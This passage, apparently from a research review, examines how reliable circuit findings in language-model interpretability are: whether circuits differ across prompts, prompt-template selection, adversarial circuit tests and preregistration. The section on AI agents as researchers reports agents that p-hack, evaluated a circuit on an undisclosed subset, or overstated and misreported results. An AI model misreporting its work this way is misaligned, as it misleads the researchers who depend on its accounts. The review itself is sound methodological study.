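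The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of more common words got 72% of the rarer-word prompts right, while the rarer bands' own circuits averaged 83%. The shortfall was 4 to 9 points in the next three models. The researchers attributed this to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words had more edges and included most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That is plausible, because the pattern didn't hold when they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger. The main result did hold there, with edges from one band helping the other bands 94–99% as much as their own.

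### Would the tests have noticed a real difference?

Failing to find specialization means little if the tests could not have detected it. The researchers estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They did find an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model, but it disappeared when they replaced ablated activations with zeros, so they regard it as a side effect of the ablation method.

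It may be too early to dismiss the advantage. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with zeros, circuits in the three largest models could hardly do the task, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. When they were replaced with average activations, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. The results are stronger evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words than against small adjustments.

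The researchers also ran a positive control, a test on models known to use two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token told the model either to copy a word from earlier in the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. The researchers then ran the same circuit search on these six models:

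| Comparison | Edge overlap | Accuracy on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.79 | about 100% |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | 58% |

Chance would be about 50%, so the tests clearly separated the two mechanisms. But copying from the prompt and recalling a table are very different mechanisms, so the positive control doesn't show that the tests would detect a subtler difference, such as one between two ways of copying.

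Another test, the interchange intervention, doesn't depend on circuits. The researchers copied part of the model's internal state, the residual stream at the final token, from one prompt into another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target answer. If the targets were "river" for the first prompt and "candle" for the second, the model should answer "river" to the second. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time when the two prompts came from different bands, within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for prompts from the same band.

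However, these figures come from the layer where the intervention worked best, which was late in every model (for example, layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M). By then, the model may have already found the answer. The test is therefore good evidence that the model represents its answer the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it finds the answer the same way.

### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

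*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also warns that a common way of testing circuits can hide differences between them. In an edge-level evaluation, the researcher keeps only the circuit's edges and ablates all the others. In a source-level evaluation, they keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one in the circuit.

Suppose a head has edges to 300 later inputs, and the search selected three of them. An edge-level test keeps only those three, while a source-level test keeps all 300. If another circuit includes three different edges from the same head, a source-level test treats the two circuits as identical at that head.

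The researchers found that the universal core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B was about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. A source-level score can therefore make a set of edges look nearly complete even when the computation depends on edges that the search left out.

The 85-point gap is an extreme case because the universal core contains only the edges found in every condition. A complete circuit would gain less from the extra edges. But researchers comparing circuits from different prompts often look at the shared part, where the inflation is worst. They could easily conclude from a source-level test that a few universal edges carry out the whole task.

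### How strong is the contrary evidence?

If two circuits describe the same computation, each should work on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, and in seven pairs neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts, so noise in the choice of edges is unlikely to explain all seven.

Even so, circuits can fail to transfer without there being two separate mechanisms. A single mechanism might have 100 edges, with two sets of prompts that each need 80 of them but share only 60. Each circuit would then lack 20 edges that the other prompts need, and both could fail to transfer. Nainani and colleagues found something like this when they tested GPT-2 small on prompts that repeated both names. The model used the original IOI heads but also needed paths that the original prompts did not require.

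The size of the failures also suggests that the mechanisms are partly shared. In the positive control, a circuit for one rule was nearly useless for the other. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the IOI circuit found on ordinary names still reproduced most of the model's behaviour on prompts with letters. For the questions about boxes in Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues found that edge overlap fell steadily from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth, and transfer weakened with distance in the same way. This looks more like a gradual shift in how much the model relies on different parts than a switch from one mechanism to another.

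The near-zero kappa in *Explanation Multiplicity* is weaker evidence, partly because many of the circuits barely did the task. A third of them had only 10 edges, and pairs of these smallest circuits disagreed on 48% of prompts, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Accurate circuits can also have a low kappa. In the word-copying experiment, pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands and near zero for pairs from the same band. For example, if two circuits each get 92% of prompts right and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85%, of prompts, but their kappa will be zero. Oddly, pairs from the same band had a lower kappa than pairs from different bands, possibly because each repeated search had its own test prompts. The results for different bands are enough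 to show that circuits can work on one another's prompts and still have a low kappa.

The full GPT-2 small model almost never ranks the wrong name above the right one on standard IOI prompts, so nearly all of a circuit's mistakes come from ablating the rest of the model. Kappa therefore mostly measures whether two ablations cause mistakes on the same prompts. Different mechanisms could give a low kappa, but so could two incomplete copies of the same mechanism. For a baseline, researchers could find accurate circuits using identical settings on fresh samples of prompts and compute the kappa between them. If that were also near zero, the low kappa between specifications would not be evidence of different mechanisms.

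### Which test answers which question?

Researchers also disagree about what would make two circuits the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which circuits in different models could correspond. They could do the same job, occupy similar positions, emerge at a similar stage of training, interact with other components in similar ways, or have similar geometry in the model's weights or activations. Circuits can correspond in some of these ways but not others. Trott examined four Pythia models, each in nine versions that shared the same design and training data but had different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all versions, but their positions varied a good deal more than their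 timing.

The tests in circuit studies measure different kinds of sameness too:

| Test | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | Did the searches select the same connections? | Different edges can do the same job, and the same edge can carry different information |
| Transfer | Does each circuit work on the other's prompts? | A large circuit can contain two mechanisms and pass, while an incomplete one can fail |
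| Interchange intervention | Can the model use an internal state from one prompt in the other? | The model may have reached that state in different ways |
| Comparison of signals | Do the same heads respond to the same information? | Different signals may still serve the same overall procedure |

This explains how researchers can reach opposite conclusions from similar results. Chen and colleagues found accurate circuits that shared hardly any edges and wrote of "competing mechanisms". The word-copying researchers found circuits that differed but transferred, and concluded that there was a single mechanism. Franco and colleagues found different signals entering the same heads in ABBA and BABA prompts and regard these as distinct mechanisms. Someone who defines a mechanism as a broad procedure, such as removing the repeated name, could accept all their measurements and still say that GPT-2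 small has one mechanism for IOI.

Low edge overlap between circuits is poor evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. When researchers change only the words in a prompt or draw a new sample, the circuits they find are probably alternative, somewhat noisy descriptions of one computation. The model probably does use partly different computations, built largely from the same components, when researchers change where the answer is, how the prompt labels it or the order of the names.

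This reading could be wrong about words, because the evidence comes mainly from a copying task that probably has only one mechanism, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a task where meaning matters, unusual words might lead a model to use a different mechanism. The word-copying study also didn't distinguish between uses of an edge at different positions in the prompt, so it could have missed mechanisms that use the same edges in different places.

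It could also be wrong about structure, because none of these studies ran all four tests on the same circuits. Pythia-160M would be a good model to test first. Its circuits for copying rare and common words transfer well, while its IOI circuits form many groups that follow the wording of the prompt. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one group works on another group's prompts. If it does, much of the apparent sensitivity to wording in that model may also be phantom specialization.

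## Do researchers select the prompts that give good circuits?

Publishing only the best of ten templates could raise a circuit's reported faithfulness from about 0.70 to 0.85, but nobody seems to have measured how often circuit researchers do this. Measuring it would require knowing every template the researchers tried, and papers usually list only the ones the researchers kept. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it has other possible explanations.

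### Audits of interpretability research

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, came closest to an audit. They built an AI evaluator that reads a research report, reruns the code and goes through a checklist, and applied it to 30 interpretability projects, ten by humans and twenty by AI agents. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the results support the conclusions.

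These failure rates are high partly because a project had to pass a check in all three runs of the evaluator. Many of the reproducibility failures were ordinary programming problems, such as missing packages. Bai and colleagues found a case of undisclosed data selection, but they didn't count the prompts that researchers had tried and dropped.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists cherry-picking as one of the field's pitfalls but doesn't estimate how common it is. It also mentions Second Look Research, a project that replicates interpretability and AI safety studies. Replications can show whether a result holds up, but not which prompts the original researchers discarded.

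### What researchers disclose

The clearest evidence of selection comes from researchers who report it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a single prompt to its answer. The nodes in these graphs are features, patterns of activity that often represent a concept, rather than attention heads. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the main path runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

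Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the examples they present success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Only about half of the poems they examined showed signs that the model had planned its rhymes in advance.

Selecting prompts with clear graphs does little to weaken the claims researchers make, because the researchers present these examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist. One good example can show that the model is able to plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Suppose the model uses a two-step mechanism on 90% of the prompts with clear graphs and 40% of the others. If a quarter of the prompts have clear graphs, the model uses the mechanism on 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40% = 52.5% of all prompts, but a reader who sees only the clear graphs would guess 90%.

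As a precaution, Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the examples, and they labelled and grouped the features before seeing the results. They also chose prompts whose graphs they could understand, which differs from choosing templates for high faithfulness. Circuit researchers who work with templates rarely publish a comparable success rate.

### Stricter tests of published circuits

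If researchers choose prompts that make their circuits look good, those circuits should do worse when other people test them. In 2024, two groups tested well-known circuits, all from small models that are now mainly of historical interest.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits. Programmers had deliberately built two of them into small transformers, and researchers had discovered the other four. The discovered circuits were for IOI, greater-than, induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier) and docstring (predicting the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function). An ideal circuit should pass three tests:

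- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is as likely to outperform the model as the model is to outperform the circuit.
- Independence: when researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains has no relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary edges.

The two built-in circuits gave the expected results. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none of the tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without much loss of faithfulness. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model.

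These results are weak evidence about prompt selection because Shi and colleagues used Conmy and colleagues' existing datasets. Choosing favorable prompts can't explain why a circuit fails on prompts much like the ones its discoverers used.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran a harsher test by searching for the inputs on which three published circuits were least like the full model. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs, and used the corrupted prompts to ablate everything outside the circuit. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is 0 when the two give every token the same probability. If the model gives an answer a probability of 1, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of e⁻⁵, or about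 0.7%.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI pair, the model completed "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", while the circuit ranked "them" higher. Several of the other worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The greater-than circuit did better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst pairs.

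The averages are high partly because the corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object, whereas the original datasets kept both the same. With the original pairing, the averages were lower, but the worst IOI pair was 15.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution would be about 4.9 above it, so the circuit does much worse on some prompts than a normal distribution would predict.

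In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the original IOI circuit and three that automatic methods had found. The circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of prompts where the model chose the right name, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of prompts where it chose the wrong one. Standard tests barely detect this problem because the model's errors are so rare. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could disagree with the model on every error and still agree with it 99% of the time overall.

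Many of the errors that the original circuit fails to reproduce depend on attention heads it left out. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a token position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

Leaving the model's failures out of the discovery dataset could cause such a gap, but it can't be its only cause, because the gap also appears when failures are included. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the discovery prompts wrong on a set of difficult science questions, and a circuit with 1% of the model's edges preserved 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. The gap may also arise because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. For Llama-3.1 8B on the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges preserved 54.9% of the errors and 46.7%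 of the equally close correct answers. For IOI, however, the circuits still missed more errors than equally close correct answers.

### Why failure doesn't prove selection

A circuit tends to do worse on new prompts even if the researcher wrote one template, ran one search and published the result. The search for worst cases is itself a form of selection, because every circuit has a worst pair among a million, even if the researchers chose their prompts fairly.

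A better test would compare each published circuit with new circuits found in the same way. Suppose someone writes nine new templates for a task, finds a circuit for each, and measures every circuit's faithfulness on its own template. Without selection, the published circuit would have a one in ten chance of scoring highest, so one such result would be weak evidence of selection. But if 12 of 20 published circuits scored highest, instead of the expected two, selection would be a likely explanation, though the original researchers might also have written clearer templates.

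Psychologists can look for another sign of selection, an excess of p-values just below 0.05. The equivalent in circuit research, an excess of faithfulness scores just above a target such as 0.80, would not be good evidence of selection. Researchers often choose the smallest circuit that reaches the target, so scores would cluster there even if nobody selected prompts.

### Two accounts of the same network

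Published accounts can also conflict when prompt selection is impossible. In the best-known case, small networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Each network receives two permutations of five items and must output the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 such permutations, so researchers can test all 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and finds the permutation that matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup but concluded that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put item 5 first. Each neuron fires only when the answer is certainly not in a particular set,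 and together the neurons rule out every wrong answer. Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their own equally well. Apart from one very simple case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both research groups had correctly described properties of individual neurons but hadn't fully explained how the neurons produce an answer together. They proposed a third account that explains both properties. They compared it with the coset account by trying to use each to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 networks without checking every input. The coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The new account guaranteed 50% on average, and at least 95% for 45 of the networks. They therefore claim to understand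 only about half of the networks.

All three papers passed peer review. The disagreement can't have come from the choice of prompts, because every group had access to all the inputs. The first two groups noticed different patterns in the same kind of network, and their experiments weren't strict enough to decide between them. For example, Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the network and checking the effect on its accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the results pointed in the same direction. Conflicting circuits in the literature are therefore poor evidence that someone selected prompts, because circuit researchers have the same freedom to interpret what they find, as well as freedom to choose the dataset.

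### When language models label data

Prompt selection has received more attention in research that uses language models to label data. A researcher might ask a model to classify thousands of texts and then run a statistical test on the labels. Rewording the prompt can change the labels, which makes it easy to p-hack, or try different analyses until one gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites Baumann and colleagues (2025) on this threat.

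Thomas and colleagues tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. The first task was to judge whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. The second was to judge which of two days' meals had fewer calories, when the second day should have had fewer about half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. For the reviews, 73.9% of the hacks that succeeded on one model failed on the next model released, and for the meals, 72.7% did.

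The result for the meals is close to chance. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a hack would fail on the next model about 69% of the time. The experiment also shows only what a dishonest researcher could do, because Thomas and colleagues tried the combinations themselves and didn't study how other researchers behave.

Circuit researchers can rerun a search just as easily, so they could also select prompts that give good results. But the failure rates for labelling don't apply to circuits. When two prompts give a review conflicting labels, at most one label is right, because the prompt doesn't affect whether a person wrote the review. Two different circuits can both be right, because changing the prompt can change what the model does.

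### AI agents as researchers

AI agents now do some interpretability research. Thomas and colleagues write that such systems often p-hack without human direction. They cite two studies but give no rates.

Bai and colleagues found more specific problems in their sample:

- An agent studying how a model completes acronyms evaluated its circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. The correlation it reported between the circuit's and the model's logits was 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full dataset, so this hidden choice made the circuit look worse.
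- An agent replicating the IOI study concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
- An agent studying multilingual prompts reported a neuron's effect on a single translation task as if it were the average over all the tasks.

The third case is closest to selective reporting, but Bai and colleagues call it a hallucination, and the agent may not have compared the tasks and picked the best one. These examples come from interpretability research, so they are more relevant to circuits than the labelling experiments. They still don't show how often agents select prompts or whether human researchers do the same.

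Agents could make selection much easier to measure, because they can log every prompt they write and every search they run. An auditor could then count the templates an agent tried and check whether the one it reported had the highest faithfulness.

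## Can circuit research be preregistered?

Readers of a circuit study usually can't tell which prompts the researchers tried and dropped. Psychologists address this kind of problem mainly through preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, data and analysis before they see any results. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper to see which choices the researchers made later.

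Medical researchers adopted preregistration first. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists began preregistering studies later, mostly on free websites such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted.

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the researchers carry out the study, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. The researchers then have less reason to hunt for a positive result.

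### What preregistration changed in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives could plausibly explain the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

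Preregistration without advance review has a weaker record. When psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, the average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples.

One possible reason is that researchers often depart from their plans without mentioning it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined early studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They could check only 27 of the 38 plans because the others were hard to identify or lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. Two of the 27 studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the paper didn't fully disclose, most often in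 the analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12).

Some of these changes were probably harmless. One study recruited 81 children instead of 80 by mistake, and its authors reported the error. But preregistration is supposed to settle choices like exclusion rules in advance.

Later reviews found the same problem. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared plans and papers for 300 studies and found that undisclosed changes were frequent and plans often lacked detail. More comprehensive templates typically produced more usable plans. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers it checked had followed their plans or disclosed all changes.

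### Early attempts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually rely on a fixed test set that they don't use while developing a model, rather than on preregistration. A test set doesn't help much when they write the prompts in it themselves. Some have tried preregistration, at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers judged proposals before the researchers had run the experiments.

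A more recent attempt shows how easily enforcement can fail. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, used an AI agent to test whether ideas from physics could help compress language models. The predictions went into git, a system that records every version of a file, before the agent ran the pilot experiments. The project's catalogue lists 18 finished studies, 17 with negative results. The project also included a program meant to block any paper without an earlier plan, but Lu later discovered that nobody had connected it and found no evidence that it had ever run.

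### Registering the prompts

Vaccaro's preregistration template for experiments on AI agents is also a good starting point for circuit studies. Researchers using it specify the exact model version, all the settings and the full text of every prompt, since small changes in wording can change the results.

Researchers also have to describe their pilot tests, including how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one isn't misconduct, but the researcher may have chosen the one that gave the expected result. Circuit researchers would gain a lot from this part of the preregistration template, because they rarely report the prompt templates they rejected.

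Researchers who want to show that a result holds for several prompts or models must list them all in advance and report them all, because results can vary widely with such choices. Vaccaro's anchoring simulation combined nine models, three general instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On Vaccaro's scale, 0 means that the anchor has no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative to above 1.

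A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show anchoring and call the finding robust. Some of the variation may come from real differences in how strongly the nine models anchor, though, rather than from arbitrary choices. Vaccaro offers the simulation only as an illustration and doesn't conclude whether language models show anchoring.

### Waiting for the next model

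Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. Once a model is public, a researcher can run the whole study in secret and register the plan afterwards. Thomas and colleagues propose a way around this for research that uses language models to label data:

1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
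3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first such model and report the result.

They tested the idea on the peer reviews and meal diaries, where any effect had to be false. Most false effects failed on the next model, so the method would have blocked 73.9% of them for the reviews and 72.7% for the meals. They also preregistered their own experiment. Of the seven combinations of task and prompt that had produced a false effect on the last model before registration, six failed on the first eligible model after it.

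These rates are less impressive next to a baseline. Only 23 of 197 valid combinations of model and prompt produced a false effect for the reviews, and 44 of 184 did for the meals. A prompt picked at random would have failed to produce one about 88% of the time for the reviews and 76% for the meals, more often than the manipulated prompts failed.

Most of the protection probably comes from the commitment itself, which limits the researcher to one attempt on the new model instead of eleven. Waiting for a new model without a commitment would not have helped much, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one prompt.

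The delay is short, with a median wait of 10.3 days for someone who registered on a random day during the study period. The method also didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built a true difference into the meal data, a test on the next model confirmed it about as often as a second test on the original model did.

### Would a new model have the same circuit?

Preregistered predictions are harder to test on a new model when they are about circuits. The author of a peer review is the same whichever model labels the review, but a new model may use a different circuit. For example, name order separates the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, while wording separates those in Pythia-160M. If a prediction based on one of these models failed on the other, the circuits found in both could still be correct.

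Suppose a researcher thinks a circuit has a 50% chance of showing how the model works and a 50% chance of being a product of the chosen prompts. Suppose also that a real circuit has a 60% chance of turning up in the next model, and an artefact has a 10% chance. If the next model has the circuit, the probability that the original was real rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. In a labelling task, a real effect should show up in almost any good model. If the chance of that were 95% instead of 60%, not finding the effect would reduce the probability to 5%.

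Waiting for a new model to test a preregistered claim suits claims about language models in general, such as the claim that they complete IOI prompts by suppressing the repeated name. A claim about one model should instead be tested with new prompts on the same model, or at most on another copy trained with a different random seed, like the Pythia versions that Trott compared, though even a new seed could lead to a different circuit.

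Circuit researchers need access to a model's internal activity, so most of them would have to wait for a model with public weights. They may also have to adapt their software to the model's design, and they should state in the plan which adaptations they can make after seeing it.

### Two preregistered studies

Mahale preregistered *Explanation Multiplicity*, a circuit study which found that defensible choices often lead to conflicting accounts of a circuit. Mahale fixed the decision thresholds on 6 August 2026 and put a dated tag on the plan in a public repository before the main run. The paper is dated six days later, so preregistration need not be slow. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, to avoid presenting either as a surprise.

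A separate append-only log lists every departure from the plan, with its date and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the affected result. When some confidence intervals proved unusable, Mahale reported the estimates without them instead of designing a better method, because choosing a method in response to a result is the behaviour the study is about.

The plan didn't prevent every problem. One registered hypothesis was that the statements a company might file would disagree more often than the circuits' answers did. The gap was 0.33, above the registered threshold of 0.10, so the hypothesis passed. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the gap fell short of the threshold at six of the ten sizes. The paper reports both results and states which one was in the plan. It also reports the failure of another hypothesis, that discovered circuits would be just as consistent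 as random ones.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, preregistered a study of how small language models lose a rule during training. A model first learned to continue prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she", reaching 94% accuracy on new examples. Later in training, its accuracy fell almost to zero, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule.

They scored every registered prediction in a public ledger. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or an experiment had failed a quality check set out in the plan. For seven groups of predictions, they had named in advance a result that would count as a serious failure, and two of these results occurred.

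One of the two led to a main finding of the paper. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that adding enough evidence for the rule to the training text would bring the rule back, but it didn't return at any dose. They then suspected that much of the evidence had come too late in training. They registered and dated a further test after reading the first results but before starting the new training runs. The rule didn't return in that test either.

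In a second experiment, Li and Sreedhar changed "an" to "a" before vowels until the evidence for and against the rule was about equal. They predicted that at least two of three models would stay at or above 80% accuracy. The models scored 76%, 69% and 55%. Li and Sreedhar think this result is broadly compatible with their expectations, but they recorded the prediction as failed because the written criterion was clear.

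They trained 18 more models with new random seeds for a later replication and have not looked at the results. Their work on attention heads was exploratory and not preregistered. In models that kept the rule, a single head in the last layer carried 75–90% of the preference for "she". That finding would be easy to register as a prediction for the 18 new models.

Neither study registered in advance which components would make up a circuit. They show that interpretability researchers can preregister their work, but they don't show that anyone can yet predict a circuit well enough to pass a registered test.

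### Is circuit research too exploratory?

Circuit researchers can explore freely, report that part of the work as exploration, and then register predictions before a final test on new prompts. A plan written on the first day would be mostly guesswork, because researchers often begin without knowing which heads matter and may discover what the task is only by trying prompts. Vaccaro argues that registering predictions before the final test makes a surprising discovery more credible, because readers can see that it survived a test it could have failed.

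Researchers can also register a rule for decisions they expect to make during the study. Vaccaro's example is to give a model more context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and harder questions if it is above 90%. In a circuit study, the rule could be to replace a template only if the model gets too many of the template's prompts wrong, regardless of how faithful the circuit is.

### What stops someone from looking first?

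The weights of GPT-2 small have been public since 2019, so a researcher can find a circuit first and then preregister it as a prediction. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistration most, because researchers can search through so many versions unnoticed. Vaccaro is replying to an argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Publishing the final code doesn't reveal such a search, since the code can reproduce the reported result without showing the earlier versions.

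Preregistration requires researchers to declare which tests they have already run, so leaving one out becomes a false statement. This won't stop someone determined to lie, but it gives honest researchers who would otherwise forget their first ten prompt templates a reason to keep a record.

A researcher could also register many plans and mention only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans and OSF makes plans public after a set period. These are advantages over git, which Mahale, Lu, and Li and Sreedhar all used. The date on a git commit comes from the researcher's computer and is easy to change, so a third-party registry is better evidence of when a plan existed.

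The most reliable solution is to test predictions on something the researcher couldn't have seen. For circuits, this could be a set of prompts that someone else writes after registration, or a model that hasn't finished training at that point.

### Isn't a registered prompt just as arbitrary?

Preregistering a single template doesn't make it representative. If the model uses a different circuit for other wordings, a study with one template will miss this whether or not it was preregistered. Vaccaro accepts this point and suggests registering a set of prompts, along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case.

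The rule for reporting results matters as much as the set of prompts. In the earlier example of a researcher who tries ten templates, faithfulness had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the best of the ten reached 0.80 in 82% of cases. If the researcher instead registers all ten and promises to report their average, the amount of work is the same, but the standard deviation of that average is 0.10/√10, or about 0.03. The average would reach 0.80 less than once in 1,000 attempts.

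### Can a plan make up for a weak theory?

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is informative only if its model closely matches the theory. If the match is poor, they say, better statistics won't help much. They see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead to better theories.

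Registering a prediction achieves little if the theory is so loose that results in either direction can count as a discovery. *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), a blog post, gives the example of a preregistered study which reported that seeing inequality in everyday life made people less willing to support redistribution in public. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

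In *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers responded to a paper by Szollosi and colleagues, whose original title he quotes. He agreed with almost all of their main arguments but defended preregistration as a practical tool against bias, which even astrophysicists need. Donkin and Szollosi replied in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that they had meant only that preregistration is not a sign of good science, and that the field should reward good arguments instead of any one method. *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies*, a talk at the 2025 SIPS psychology conference, argues that strong theories go unappreciated partly because judging them takes skill and time, and that preregistration can help.

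The criticism applies to much circuit research. A prediction that some circuit will reach a faithfulness of 0.80 is weak, because the search keeps adding edges until a circuit reaches that score. Wang and colleagues made a much riskier prediction when they expected that naming Mary twice would mislead the model, because other accounts of the task might not predict it.

A plan also doesn't protect against coding mistakes. One of Lu's registered checks passed with a correlation of 0.52 between a measure of how attention fades with distance and a measure of the entropy of the model's activations. Much of the attention data turned out to be padding, the filler tokens that bring every text to the same length, and the correlation was only 0.05 without it.

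### What a circuit study could register

Suppose a researcher has explored IOI in GPT-2 small with 12 templates and has found ten attention heads that seem to matter. Before testing them on new templates, the researcher could register a plan like this invented one:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt population | Sentences in which one of two named people gives the other something. 20 new templates, each in ABBA and BABA order, with full word lists |
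| Pilot history | All 12 earlier templates with their faithfulness scores, including four that the researcher dropped, and the reasons |
| Exclusions | Keep prompts the model gets wrong. Replace a template only if the model prefers the right name on fewer than 80% of its prompts, and use the next one on a backup list |
| Metric and ablation | Logit difference. Ablate with activations from prompts in which a third name replaces the repeated one |
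| Predicted components | The ten heads, by layer and number. At least five will be among the 14 heads with the largest effects in each name order |
| Failure | Fewer than five of the ten heads reach the top 14 in either order, or faithfulness is outside 0.8 to 1.2 on more than five templates |

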